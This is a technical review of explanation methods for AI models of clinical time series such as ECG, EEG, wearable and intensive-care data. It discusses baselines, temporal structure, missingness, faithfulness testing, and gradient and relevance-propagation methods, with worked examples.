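# Explaining AI models of physiological signals and patient records over time: the methods and how well they have been tested

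## Clinical sequences, the models that read them, and what counts as an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence for clinical sequences is the study of why a model made a particular prediction from medical data ordered in time. The data include heart traces, brain recordings, hospital records, and readings from smartwatches and intensive-care monitors. The predictions range from a diagnosis to a patient's risk of dying. Most of the models are deep neural networks. Training adjusts their many internal numbers, called weights, until their outputs fit a large set of examples. Reading the weights does not tell a doctor why one patient got a high score, so an explanation method provides something a person can inspect, such as a coloured trace, a short rule or a similar past case.

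Researchers developed most of these methods for photographs and text. Di Martino and Delmastro (2022), in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, warn that methods carried over from those fields may miss patterns that recur in time and correlations between sensors. Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) also note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* that people understand a photograph at sight, but few can do the same with a signal. Judging a heatmap on a heart trace takes training, whereas anyone can see whether a heatmap on a photograph covers the dog or the lawn.

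### Four kinds of record

A waveform is a dense, regular series of measurements. The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and the electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's through electrodes on the scalp. An optical pulse sensor shines light into the skin to measure how blood volume changes with each heartbeat. Much ECG research uses PTB-XL, a public collection that Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues presented in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (2020), with labels from up to two cardiologists. According to *ECG-image-database*, a later dataset that draws on it, PTB-XL holds 21,799 ten-second recordings from 18,869 patients. Each recording has twelve leads, which measure the heart's electrical activity from different angles, and each lead has 500 samples a second, for a total of 60,000 values per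 recording.

Wearable data are recorded at a slower rate and have more gaps, since people take their watches off. In *LSM-2* (2025), a study of models that learn from incomplete sensor data, each sample covers one day for one person, with 26 features for each of the day's 1,440 minutes. The features come from sensors for pulse, movement, skin conductance, altitude and temperature. *OpenMHC* (2026) covers much longer periods, with more than 67 million hours of recordings from 11,894 participants, or nearly eight months per person on average.

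An intensive-care chart is a table of variables by time. Monitors record heart rate and blood pressure almost continuously, but lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, may have only two entries in a day. The empty cells are informative too, because doctors tend to order a lactate test when a patient worries them. A model can therefore respond to the doctor's decision to order the test as well as to its result, and an explanation that names only "lactate" doesn't show which of the two mattered.

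Records of successive visits are coarser still. In a typical case, *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026) trained a model on nationwide Austrian hospital claims from 1997 to 2009. These data contain no signal trace. Each patient is represented as a series of admissions, days or years apart, and each admission as a set of codes from ICD-10, the international catalogue of diagnoses. The model also receives the time between admissions.

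### One heartbeat on the ECG

Explanations of ECG models usually point to part of the heartbeat, so readers need to know what the parts are called. Every beat begins with an electrical impulse that spreads through the atria (the two upper chambers), pauses, and then activates the ventricles (the two lower chambers, which pump blood out of the heart). The ventricles then recover electrically before the next beat. The sizes and most of the durations below come from Martinek, Ladrova and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods*. The PR limits and most of the clinical readings come from Namjouyan, Sejdić and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation*.

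| Part | What it records | Typical size and duration | What a change can suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| P wave | Activation of the atria | 0.1–0.2 mV, 60–80 ms | Absent or much reduced in atrial fibrillation, a disordered rhythm of the atria |
| PR interval | Time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex | 120–200 ms | Above 200 ms: first-degree atrioventricular block, a slowed passage to the ventricles |
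| QRS complex | Rapid activation of the ventricles | About 1 mV, 80–120 ms | Above 120 ms: bundle branch block, a fault in the wiring of one ventricle |
| ST segment | The plateau between activation and recovery, normally close to the flat line | 100–120 ms | Raised: acute injury to the heart muscle; lowered: ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply |
| T wave | Recovery of the ventricles | 0.1–0.3 mV, 120–160 ms | Flattened or inverted: ischaemia or a disturbance of blood salts |

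The R peak is the tallest point of the QRS complex, and the time between successive R peaks gives the heart rate. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave.

The height of a deflection on an ECG is a poor guide to its medical importance. Namjouyan and colleagues report that, in most leads, a rise of 0.1 mV at the start of the ST segment counts as abnormal. That is about a tenth of the height of a normal QRS complex. A method that favours tall deflections therefore tends to give little weight to the ST segment, where cardiologists look for signs of a heart attack.

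Some diagnoses also depend on more than one beat. The signs of atrial fibrillation, for example, are a missing P wave and irregular spacing between beats. Researchers sometimes condense a recording into a single representative beat before training, as Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) did in *Signal or noise*, a comparison of 12 attribution methods on ECG models. A model trained on that input cannot use irregular spacing, so no explanation of the model should include it.

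### How models read a sequence

Most models that read these sequences belong to one of three families of neural network. A convolutional network slides short filters along the signal, and each filter responds to a particular local shape. Arends and colleagues trained one with 22 convolutional layers and filters seven samples wide, which cover about 14 milliseconds of trace in the first layer. Every two layers, the network halves the length of the signal and doubles the number of channels, so later layers combine evidence from longer stretches. A recurrent network moves through the sequence one step at a time and updates a memory at each step. Doctor AI, an early model of this type, predicted a patient's next visit from earlier diagnoses and medications, and GRU-D added the pattern of missing measurements to the input. A transformer relates all the elements of a sequence to one another directly,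 through attention weights that set how much each element draws on every other. *Graph-Enhanced Disease Trajectory Discovery and Temporal Endpoint Forecasting* (2026) traces the move to transformers for patient records, from BEHRT and Med-BERT to Delphi-2M, which forecasts many future conditions over long horizons. Attention alone does not represent elapsed time, so designers have to add time to the input. CEHR-BERT does this with timestamps, as *Structure-aware Hypergraph Transformer for Diagnosis Prediction in Electronic Health Records* (2025) describes.

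Deep networks do not always outperform older methods. On the wearable data of *OpenMHC*, carefully tuned older methods such as XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, were highly competitive with large pretrained models. When a simpler model does as well, there is less reason to explain a complicated one.

### Kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate procedure computes after the model has been trained. An ante-hoc model, also called inherently interpretable, has a structure that supplies the explanation. For instance, its output may be a sum of one term per variable, or may depend on how closely a new patient resembles a few stored cases. With a post-hoc method, both the model and the explanation of it can be wrong. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour around a single case, and Di Martino and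 Delmastro note that the result may be unfaithful if the original is strongly non-linear even close to that case. Post-hoc methods are nonetheless the usual choice. *Current methods in explainable artificial intelligence and future prospects for integrative physiology* (Finzel, 2025) lists 85 publications, and all five that it marks as intensive-care studies used SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the inputs.

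Explanations can also be local, accounting for one prediction for one patient, or global, describing how the model behaves overall. Researchers can build a global explanation by averaging local ones over many heartbeats. The average shows whether a pattern in one heatmap is typical of the model (or of the explanation method) or specific to that recording.

Model-agnostic methods, such as LIME, work with any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. Model-specific methods also need access to the network's interior. Grad-CAM, for example, uses the activity of a late layer. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* applied it directly to the last convolutional layer of one ECG model, but for a transformer first had to rearrange the internal representations into a continuous time series.

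The explanation a user sees can take several forms. In *ExECG*, a software toolkit from a medical AI company, Jang and Jo (2026) show three of them for the same atrial fibrillation detector.

The first is an attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map. It gives each part of the input a score, called an attribution, for how much that part contributed to the prediction, and displays the scores over the trace, often as a heatmap. Four of the six attribution methods that Jang and Jo tried marked the P wave, which fits the medical account of atrial fibrillation. The other two, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++, marked different regions. Jang and Jo take the agreement of the four as a sign that the classifier relies on the P wave. That is a reasonable guess, but all four methods use gradients, which measure the model's sensitivity to small changes, so their agreement is not independent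 confirmation.

A counterfactual is an altered version of the input that would have led the model to a different prediction. The model gave one ECG a 0.0005 probability of atrial fibrillation, and the toolkit generated a similar ECG from it with a probability of 0.7712. The new trace had a weaker P wave and irregular spacing between beats, both recognised signs of atrial fibrillation. It also had irregular wave shapes that are not a direct sign of the disorder, and a reader cannot tell from the picture alone which change raised the probability.

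Concept explanations use patterns that have clinical names. Jang and Jo represented "atrial fibrillation", "sinus rhythm" (the normal rhythm), "T-wave abnormal" and "bradycardia" (a slow heartbeat) as directions inside the network, and measured how much the detector's output responded to each. The atrial fibrillation score stayed well above 0.5, the chance level, in every layer, while the T-wave and bradycardia scores were close to it. This explanation is global, meaning that it describes the detector's general behaviour and does not explain any one patient's result.

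Other forms of explanation are closer to how clinicians talk. A rule states conditions that are enough for a prediction regardless of the other variables, such as "if lactate is high and blood pressure is low, then high risk". A prototype is a typical case that the model or the explanation method compares with the new one. A written explanation gives reasons in sentences, for example that ST elevation in certain leads, with opposite changes in others, suggests a heart attack.

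Arends and colleagues rate ECG explanations on a scale from 0, a bare prediction, to 5, an expert-like account that draws on the patient's history and the literature. Attribution maps are at level 1 because they highlight part of the signal without identifying the feature that mattered. A highlighted T wave might mean that its height, its shape or the length of the QT interval mattered. The scale ranks explanations by how much they convey, not by whether they are true of the model. A fluent level 5 explanation can be wrong about the model in ways that a crude heatmap is not.

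### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used. It is plausible if it agrees with medical knowledge, whatever the model used. It is useful if it improves what a clinician understands, decides or does.

Published work often conflates the first two. Researchers show a few heatmaps that highlight sensible parts of the heartbeat and conclude that the model reasons sensibly. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Local Inspection* that such visual agreement mainly reflects what people expect to see. In their own study, they compare heatmaps with the regions that guidelines name, such as the PR interval for atrioventricular block and the ST segment for ischaemia, and present the result only as a measure of plausibility.

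Testing an explanation's faithfulness requires an experiment on the model. The simplest is the deletion test, which removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. In *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, removing the top-ranked 20% of inputs cut the model's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for a random ranking.

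How useful an explanation is depends on who uses it, and Di Martino and Delmastro distinguish clinicians, developers and patients, who want different things from one. A map can be faithful and plausible and still not help a cardiologist who had already seen the abnormality. Clinicians tend to take such maps as reassurance and seldom change a patient's management because of them, according to *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*.

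In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) show how far the answers can diverge. They took ECGs from PTB-XL and added static noise to the first second of one lead in half of the recordings with left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the muscle of the heart's main pumping chamber. They then trained a convolutional network on the altered data. Its false-positive rate for hypertrophy was 0.00 on clean test recordings, but rose to 0.43 when the researchers added the noise to every test recording. Overall accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, so the figure usually reported would hardly have revealed the fault.

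The explanations revealed that the model was relying on the noise. One method grouped the hypertrophy cases by how the model processed them and found that in one group, half of the total, the model relied on internal units that respond to the noise. The researchers had added the noise themselves and had seen false positives rise, so there is good reason to call that explanation faithful. It makes no medical sense, because static in a cable has nothing to do with the thickness of the heart. It is still very useful to a developer, and Pahde and colleagues went on to lower the false-positive rate on the noisy recordings with several correction methods. It may give a doctor a reason to distrust this particular score, but it doesn't help the doctor decide whether the patient has hypertrophy.

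If a less faithful method had marked the QRS complexes instead, a cardiologist would probably have approved the map, because tall QRS complexes are a textbook sign of hypertrophy. The fault would then have stayed in the model.

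## What temporal structure does to explanation methods

The static noise in that experiment was easy to locate with an explanation method because it was always in the same second of the same lead. Medical evidence seldom has such a fixed position. Most attribution methods treat an input as a set of separate pieces, change some of them and score each piece by its effect on the prediction. This is a fair approximation for a table of patient characteristics, where the same column always holds the age and an age means something without the other columns. In a heart trace, the same position can hold a different part of the heartbeat in each recording, and a single sample means little without the samples around it.

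### Neighbouring readings repeat one another

In an ECG sampled 500 times a second, most values barely differ from the one before. This redundancy can mislead explanation methods that remove one reading at a time. For example, if an alarm sounds whenever a heart rate exceeds 110, the series 80, 120, 120, 80 sets it off. Removing either 120 leaves the alarm on, so such a method gives both a score of zero, although together they are the only reason it sounds. Shapley values, the game-theory quantities behind SHAP, average over every combination of readings and give each 120 half the credit. But if a thousand nearly identical samples share the credit, each gets a thousandth, which is easily lost in noise. A network may also rely on one of two nearly identical samples only because of the random numbers used to start its training, and then even an importance map that accurately reflects the network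 looks arbitrary.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) tests DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for deep networks, by making one input an increasingly close copy of another. Ideally, according to the paper, the two inputs' scores would merge smoothly into one. They merged only partly for EEG channels and even less well for wearable sensors. That ideal is debatable because Shapley values by definition give identical inputs equal credit. The paper also found that attributions often changed a great deal between adjacent EEG windows, which is harder to excuse because the signal changed smoothly and the attributions shifted even when the model's output was stable.

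Grouping consecutive samples into segments reduces the redundancy, but each segment's score must then be assigned to its samples. Suppose a segment of 100 samples scores 0.4 and a segment of 10 samples scores 0.2. If every sample receives its segment's full score, the long segment ranks higher. Dividing the score equally among the samples gives them 0.004 and 0.02, so the short segment ranks higher. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, recommend dividing the score, because the samples' scores then still add up to the segment's. Doing so improved their faithfulness test results in the vast majority of cases.

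### The same event at different times

Hour 12 of an intensive-care stay may be the hour after surgery for one patient and a quiet night for another. Averaging attribution maps hour by hour across patients therefore combines different clinical situations, and a pattern that is clear in each map can disappear from the average. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) encountered this problem with a model that detects depression from two-second EEG windows. Across 140 participants, attributions over time were unstable and showed no consistent short-term pattern. They instead averaged the attributions over time to show which electrodes mattered, which gave steadier results but removed all information about timing.

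Misalignment also distorts the map for a single patient whenever the method compares the recording with a reference signal, or baseline. Integrated Gradients makes this comparison at each sample, multiplying the difference between the recording and the baseline by the model's average sensitivity to that sample along the straight line between them. If the baseline is a normal heartbeat that starts a little late, its R peak lines up with a flat stretch of the patient's trace. The difference there is large, so the map highlights that stretch because of the timing offset alone.

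Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, addressed this by shifting the baseline. They recorded ECGs from 54 people during seven activities, from sitting to running, and used a publicly available, pretrained network to recognise the activity from the ECG. Each person's sitting ECG served as the baseline. Before computing attributions, they tried every shift of the baseline within one heartbeat and kept the one that best matched the target trace, meaning the one with the largest sum of sample-by-sample products. The P and T waves received the most credit and the QRS complex little. Getnet and colleagues find this plausible because exercise changes the QRS complex least. But the alignment could also explain the result. The QRS complex is so tall that it dominates the sum of products, so the procedure tends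 to lay one QRS complex on top of the other. The two traces then differ little there, which can keep the QRS complex's credit low whatever the network relied on.

### Intervals, slopes and rhythms

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for scoring named parts of a signal, shows a heartbeat in which two samples have the same height but lie in different waves. A cardiologist would not confuse the two, but a method that processes each sample separately can use only its height.

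Trends are a worse problem for attribution maps, because no single cell contains a trend. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, draw on earlier interviews with clinicians who wanted to see the change of state behind a prediction. Their example is a sustained fall over six hours in the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness on which 15 means fully alert. If a model's risk score is the first reading minus the last, a patient who falls from 14 to 9 scores 5. Against a baseline of 15 throughout, the first reading gets −1 and the last gets +6. The map is arithmetically correct, but it highlights the low final value and does not show the fall. The last reading would also get +6 in a patient who had been at 9 all day and whose risk on this model is zero.

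Rhythm raises the same difficulty. The irregular heartbeat of atrial fibrillation appears in the gaps between R peaks. A map can mark the peaks on either side of a gap, but it would mark them the same way if the model had responded to their height rather than their spacing.

### Correlated channels

Some ECG leads can be calculated from others. Getnet and colleagues used leads I, II and III, which are recorded between the arms and the left leg, and any one of them can be calculated exactly from the other two. For example, lead III equals lead II minus lead I. A method that scores leads separately may blank lead II and leave the others unchanged, which creates a recording that no body could produce. How credit is divided among the three leads is also partly a matter of convention, because a model that reads lead III and a model that subtracts lead I from lead II are doing the same thing.

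EEG channels overlap less exactly, but preparing the data often adds to the overlap. Šarčević and Frid, like many EEG researchers, subtracted the average of all channels from each channel, which mixes a little of every electrode's signal into all the others. A high score for the electrode over the right temple is therefore weak evidence that the relevant activity arose there.

### Signals that make sense as frequencies

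A slow and a fast oscillation can pass through the same values, so no single moment distinguishes them. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) hand-built a small network, whose workings were therefore known, to separate waves of about 1 Hz (one cycle per second) from waves of about 4 Hz. One filter passes only frequencies below 2.5 Hz, another passes only those above, and the network measures how much signal remains after each. Integrated Gradients over time highlighted points at regular intervals along both waves, which did not reveal this mechanism. Applied to the input's frequency components instead, the method highlighted only the 1 Hz component for the slow wave and only the 4 Hz component for the fast one.

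The model is the same in both cases, and only the units of the explanation differ. This is possible because a signal can be converted to frequencies and back without loss, but the researcher has to choose the units. Frequencies suit a pulse signal from a moving wrist because the heart rate and the rhythm of walking occupy different bands. For EEG seizure detection, Kechris and colleagues chose statistically independent sources instead. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) point out in *FreqRISE* that most attribution methods assume the important information is concentrated somewhere in the raw input. The brief gap left by a missing P wave fits that assumption better than a change in background rhythm does.

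### When the absence of a test is informative

*MILM* (2026), a study of language models on irregular records, distinguishes two ways the pattern of measurement carries information. Informative missingness means that the presence or absence of a value is itself a clue. Informative sampling extends this to timing. For example, laboratory tests at shorter and shorter intervals may mean that a patient is getting worse.

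A model's risk score can combine the effect of ordering a lactate test with the effect of its result. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the score whenever there is a lactate result, and 0.1 for each unit above 2. A result of 3 then contributes 0.4. Deleting the result lowers the score by 0.4, while replacing it with a typical value of 1.5 lowers it by only 0.1. The 0.3 difference comes from the doctor's decision to test. If the hospital began to measure lactate in everyone, that part of the score would lose its meaning, even though the patients were the same.

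Permutation, which shuffles a variable among patients and measures how much worse the predictions become, mixes the effect of the variable's value with the effect of whether it was recorded. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026) acknowledges this for its own scores. Shuffling moved the markers for missing values along with the values, so the importance of a partly recorded variable reflects both.

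For models that read a list of events, attribution can separate the effect of a measurement's existence from the effect of its value. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, studied 48-hour intensive-care records with up to 135 variables. Inside such a model, each event is a vector that combines the variable, its value and its time. A baseline vector of zeros comes close to "no event", so attribution against it reflects whether the measurement exists. Attribution against a vector with the same variable and time but the median value reflects the measurement's value. Yeo and colleagues tried both baselines and adopted the median because it did better in their faithfulness tests, which is an odd way to choose between baselines that measure different things. Their main test also probably favoured the median, because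 it replaced a reading with another value of the same variable and never removed the measurement.

Methods can also fail outright on sparse records. TimeX, TimeX++ and ExtremalMask, which learn which inputs to keep or hide, assume dense and regular series. When Yeo and colleagues adapted them to hospital records, their explanations were about as faithful as random rankings. Yeo and colleagues suspect that their own adaptations were at fault and left the three methods out of the main comparison, so the result is little evidence of how the methods perform on ECGs.

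### What to put in place of a removed reading

Vital signs, like photographs, have no natural "off" state, so a method has to remove a reading by replacing it with a baseline value. For example, suppose four evenly spaced heart-rate readings are 80, 120, 120 and 80 beats per minute. A toy risk score adds 0.01 for every beat above 80 in each reading, and 0.5 if any reading is below 30. The two readings of 120 contribute 0.4 each, for a total of 0.8.

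Replacing the third reading with 0 removes its 0.4 from the score but adds a 0.5 penalty for a very low rate, so the score rises to 0.9. This suggests that the fast heartbeat was protecting the patient. Replacing the reading with 80 lowers the score to 0.4, which suggests that the same heartbeat was harmful. Both calculations describe the model correctly, but they compare the patient with different baselines, and a heart rate of 0 means the heart has stopped.

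The table gives the result for six common replacements, assuming a population median of 80. The credit is the original score minus the new one.

| Replacement | Third reading becomes | New score | Credit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | What if the monitor had truly read zero? |
| Population median | 80 | 0.4 | +0.4 | How much does it matter that this reading is unlike a typical patient's? |
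| Last value | 120 | 0.8 | 0 | What did this reading add to the one before? |
| Linear interpolation | 100 | 0.6 | +0.2 | How much does it matter that the reading departs from a straight line between its neighbours? |
| Nearest observed value | 120 or 80 | 0.8 or 0.4 | 0 or +0.4 | Would another reading from this patient at about this time have done as well? |
| Draws from a generative model, here 100 and 120 equally often | 100 or 120 | 0.7 on average | +0.1 | What does the reading add, given what usually accompanies the rest of the record? |

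Much software uses an all-zero baseline by default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical review, warns that this confuses "important to the model" with "not equal to zero". Getnet and colleagues object that no state of the body produces an all-zero ECG. *CardioLoom* (2026), a large pretrained ECG model, still comes with Integrated Gradients attributions computed from an all-zero trace. Its developers kept an example only if the attributions added up to the change in the model's output, within 15%. That is a sound check on the arithmetic, but accurately calculated attributions pass it with any baseline, even one that makes no medical sense.

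A baseline of zero can even hide signs of disease. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) studied recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, where a missing pressure wave is a sign of illness. In the diseased region, both the recording and the baseline are close to zero. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between them, so the region that matters most gets almost no attribution. Geiger and colleagues propose a stricter baseline that contains no evidence of the disease, is medically plausible and stays close to the patient's own recording. They used a generated healthy version of each input as the baseline, which gave more faithful attributions than the standard baselines on three medical datasets.

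However, researchers often rescale each variable so that zero represents its average, which makes the first two rows of the table nearly the same.

**The population median** is a sensible reference for a blood test, but it can't show the contribution of readings that already equal it. If the median heart rate is 80 and a patient's stays at 80 throughout, replacing the readings with the median changes nothing, so none of them gets credit for the low risk. In tests of attributions, *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) similarly found that a replacement may work well for one class of series but show little sensitivity for the other. For waveforms, an average is also a poor reference because unaligned heartbeats cancel out, leaving a nearly flat line.

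**The last value** uses only what was known at the time, which suits a model that raises alarms at the bedside. It gives credit to changes, so in the toy example the second reading, where the heart rate jumps, gets +0.4, the equally fast third reading gets zero, and the fourth, where the rate returns to normal, gets −0.4. A clinician who took the third reading's zero to mean that the heart rate was harmless would be badly misled.

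**Interpolation** also uses the next reading, which a bedside model would not yet have had, and it erases short episodes. In *Curriculum-Aware Interpolate-then-Refine* (2026), a study of filling gaps in physiological data, linear interpolation of blood pressure recovered only 0.14 of the clinical burden, measured by the time spent inside, above and below the normal range. This makes it a poor way to fill gaps, but it could be useful in an explanation, because the method would then score the short dip in pressure that interpolation removes.

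**The nearest observed value** stays within the patient's recent range. Yeo and colleagues preferred it for their main test as the closest to a realistic alternative. However, it makes a sustained abnormality hard to see, because the heartbeats next to a fast one are usually fast too. When two observed values are equally near, as in the toy example, the result also depends on how the software breaks the tie.

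**Generative models** fill the gap with plausible values, usually many of them, and average the results. The user must still decide what counts as plausible. Sampling values that fit the rest of the record gives an input credit for information it shares with other inputs, whereas sampling without regard to the rest of the record isolates the model's response to that one input. Menadjiev and colleagues, who replace whole waves of a heartbeat, also let the user sample from healthy people, patients with the same diagnosis or patients with a rival one. This choice hardly affected their faithfulness scores, and they conclude that it determines what an explanation means rather than how good it is. For hospital records, a generator should ideally reproduce which tests are ordered and when, along with their results. *Informative Missingness to Generate Irregular Clinical Time Series* (2026) reports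 early success at generating laboratory values and observation patterns together, though not yet for explanations.

### Inputs that no patient could produce

Setting half a second of a heart trace to zero produces an input unlike anything in the training data, so training did not constrain the network's output for it. If the prediction drops, the removed stretch may have mattered, or the network may only have reacted to the sudden edge. Integrated Gradients has a milder form of this weakness, because its straight path from a zero baseline starts among similarly unrealistic inputs. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) measures statistically how far altered series are from the real data, and finds that conventional masking moves them further away than its own method, TimeX++, does.

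The choice of baseline matters more in some cases than in others. Papadeas and colleagues compared a zero baseline with the training average for four classifiers on five datasets, none of them from patient care. They usually found little difference, though there were exceptions, such as one network that classified the light curves of stars. Šarčević and Frid saw little change in their ranking of electrodes under different baselines. This is not very surprising, because they had rescaled each channel to an average of zero and then averaged the attributions over time. In *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), by contrast, maps of single cells from KernelSHAP, a general-purpose version of SHAP, were the most sensitive of those compared when only the reference data changed. The baseline seems to matter most for fine detail, such as a doctor might read from a heatmap on an ECG, and least for coarse summaries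 of rescaled signals.

The choice of replacement can also change which explanation method scores best. Menadjiev and colleagues tested whether the pieces of input that a method ranked highest were those whose removal most changed the prediction, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On 100 real heartbeats, their own method scored 0.83 and KernelSHAP 0.66 when the test replaced pieces with realistic generated substitutes. With a cruder replacement, their method scored 0.37 and KernelSHAP 0.48. Each method scored higher than the other when the test removed pieces in a way similar to its own. Realistic generators can also be unreliable, and the uncertainty estimates from theirs were least accurate on the datasets where its attributions scored best.

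## Gradient and relevance methods on physiological signals

Testing replacement values means running the model again for every change. Gradient methods avoid most of that work by using derivatives, which the software used to train the network can already compute. The derivative of a score with respect to one sample of the signal is the rate at which the score would change if that sample rose slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives this rate for every sample.

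In the formulas below, $x_{c,t}$ is the voltage in lead $c$ at time $t$, and $S$ is the network's score for one diagnosis, usually before it is converted to a probability. Most of these methods return one number for each $x_{c,t}$, so the map is as large as the recording, but Grad-CAM usually returns one curve for all the leads together.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The plain gradient is the derivative itself:

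$$G_{c,t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{c,t}}$$

A positive value means a slightly higher voltage at that point would raise the score, and a negative value means it would lower the score. Many heatmaps show only the absolute value. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that this made heatmaps clearer for a large collection of photographs, where an object may be darker or lighter than its background. On an ECG, the absolute value hides whether a higher or a lower voltage would raise the score. A cardiologist needs to know this because a raised and a lowered ST segment point to different problems.

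The gradient can also be zero for a sample that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. A network whose score for a heart attack is already near its maximum may be on a similar plateau, where a little more ST elevation doesn't change the score.

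Gradient maps are noisy too. Smilkov and colleagues moved a photograph by an amount too small to see, and the gradient at a single pixel changed sharply along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of $n$ copies of the input with random noise added:

$$\hat{G}_{c,t} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_{c,t}(x + \text{noise}_i)$$

SmoothGrad recommended, based on visual inspection of its maps, adding noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the input's range, and found little visible gain from averaging over more than 50 noisy copies. That much noise may not suit an ECG. For a trace that spans 1.5 mV, it amounts to 0.15–0.3 mV, which is enough to hide a P wave and is more than the 0.1 mV of ST elevation that counts as abnormal in most leads. The averaged map would then describe how the network responds to traces in which those features are barely visible.

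Gradient times input, $x_{c,t}\,G_{c,t}$, is meant to measure how much each sample contributes to the score, whereas the plain gradient measures how sensitive the score is to that sample. The product equals the contribution exactly in a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the samples, but only approximates it in a deep network. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the method implies a baseline of zero. It also fails on a plateau, where the gradient, and therefore the product, is zero.

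Integrated Gradients deals with the plateau by averaging the gradient over a path from a baseline $x'$ to the recording:

$$IG_{c,t} = (x_{c,t} - x'_{c,t})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_{c,t}}\,d\alpha$$

With an all-zero baseline, the path for an ECG is the same trace scaled up from a flat line to full size. In the plateau example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average of 0.5 times the difference of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the scores for the recording and the baseline, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral in steps. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 50 on hospital records in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting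 Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*.

Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives equal credit to inputs that play identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cautions that such proofs still rest on assumptions, because they fix the class of methods in advance. Methods outside that class can divide the credit differently. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and both baselines are zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. If a network scored a diagnosis by the weaker of two ECG signs, an Integrated Gradients map could show only that sign, even though the score depended on both.

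### Passing credit back through the layers

DeepLIFT reaches a similar result in one backward pass. It runs the network on the recording and on a baseline, and notes how much the activity of every unit differs between the two. For a unit with a single input, the Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input:

$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

This multiplier replaces the gradient. The method multiplies the multipliers along each path through the network, adds the results across paths, and multiplies the total by the sample's difference from the baseline. In the plateau example, $m$ is 1/2 and the attribution is again 1. *ISeeU* (2019) applied DeepLIFT to a network that predicts deaths in intensive care.

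DeepLIFT saves time, but its maps depend on how the network divides its calculation into layers. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule amounts to applying Integrated Gradients separately at each layer. Two networks that give the same output for every possible recording can therefore receive different DeepLIFT maps, although Integrated Gradients would give them identical maps.

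Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats the division until it reaches the input. If $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

A unit that receives 0.10 from one input and 0.05 from another passes two-thirds of its relevance to the first and one-third to the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Positive relevance marks evidence for the diagnosis, and negative relevance marks evidence against it.

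LRP has many variants. The ε rule adds a small constant to the denominator so that sums near zero don't produce enormous scores, but it loses some relevance during propagation. Another common rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that researchers should justify the rule they choose for each layer, because different rules give different maps. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) notes that the ε rule can never assign relevance to an input of zero, and recommends special rules for the first layer.

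For many ECG models, LRP's basic rule gives essentially the same result as gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that this happens in networks made of piecewise-linear units, including the widely used ReLU, when the constant is close to zero and the calculation includes the units' bias terms. If a paper reports that the two methods agree on such a network, the agreement follows from the algebra and is not evidence about the heart.

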